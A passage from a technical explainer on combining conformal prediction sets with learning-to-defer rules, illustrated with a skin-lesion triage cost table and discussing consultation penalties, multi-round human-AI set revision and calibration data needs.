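| Answer "benign" | 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| Answer "melanoma" | 2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.30 |
| Refer to a doctor | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.42 |

The trained system refers the patient. A THR set with τ = 0.15 would contain only "benign", and a system that acts on single-label sets would choose the action with the highest loss of the three.

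Penalizing consultations also gives control over the workload. When Montreuil and colleagues gradually raised the penalties for each consultation, the share of inputs that the model handled on its own rose from 77% to 94%.

### When a set is still worth having

A deferral rule determines who should answer but doesn't help that person choose an answer. If the person uses a shortlist, set size matters again, subject to conditions on how the list affects their answers. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds on the earlier scheme in which the person proposes a set and the model revises it, with limits on how often the model removes the true label or fails to add it. The smallest sets that meet both limits use two thresholds, one for labels the person proposed and one for all others.

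The new version covers conversations with several rounds, where the model's sets influence what the person proposes next. Calibration on past data no longer works here, so the method adjusts both thresholds after each case, once the right answer is known. It keeps the long-run rates of both kinds of failure within the chosen limits without assumptions about the person or the data. In a crowdsourcing study with picture puzzles, tighter limits changed people's accuracy in the expected direction. The method is limited because it needs the right answer after every case, and a clinic may learn the true diagnosis months later or never.

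Sets can also help when the costs are unknown during training. A cost-based surrogate needs the costs in advance, but a set can be used with costs specified later, by choosing the action with the lowest worst-case cost over the labels in the set. If a set contains both "benign" and "melanoma", the worst-case costs of the three actions in the table are 20, 2 and 1, so the choice is again to refer. Good probability estimates would work even better, because they let us compute each action's expected cost under any costs. The set's advantage is that its marginal coverage holds even when the probabilities are wrong.

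Learning to defer also requires a record of the expert's answers, and new records for each new expert. Set-based deferral can start without such records, and Bary and colleagues showed that it needs relatively few even to choose among experts.

The two approaches can also be combined: a system can decide whether to defer by comparing the model's and the expert's chances of being right, then give the expert a prediction set for each deferred input. Babbar and colleagues calibrated τ on the inputs the system keeps. If the deferral rule is fixed first, calibrating on the deferred inputs instead would make the guarantee apply to exactly the cases the expert sees. However, a system that defers 10% of inputs would need about 10,000 labelled examples to obtain 1,000 for calibration.
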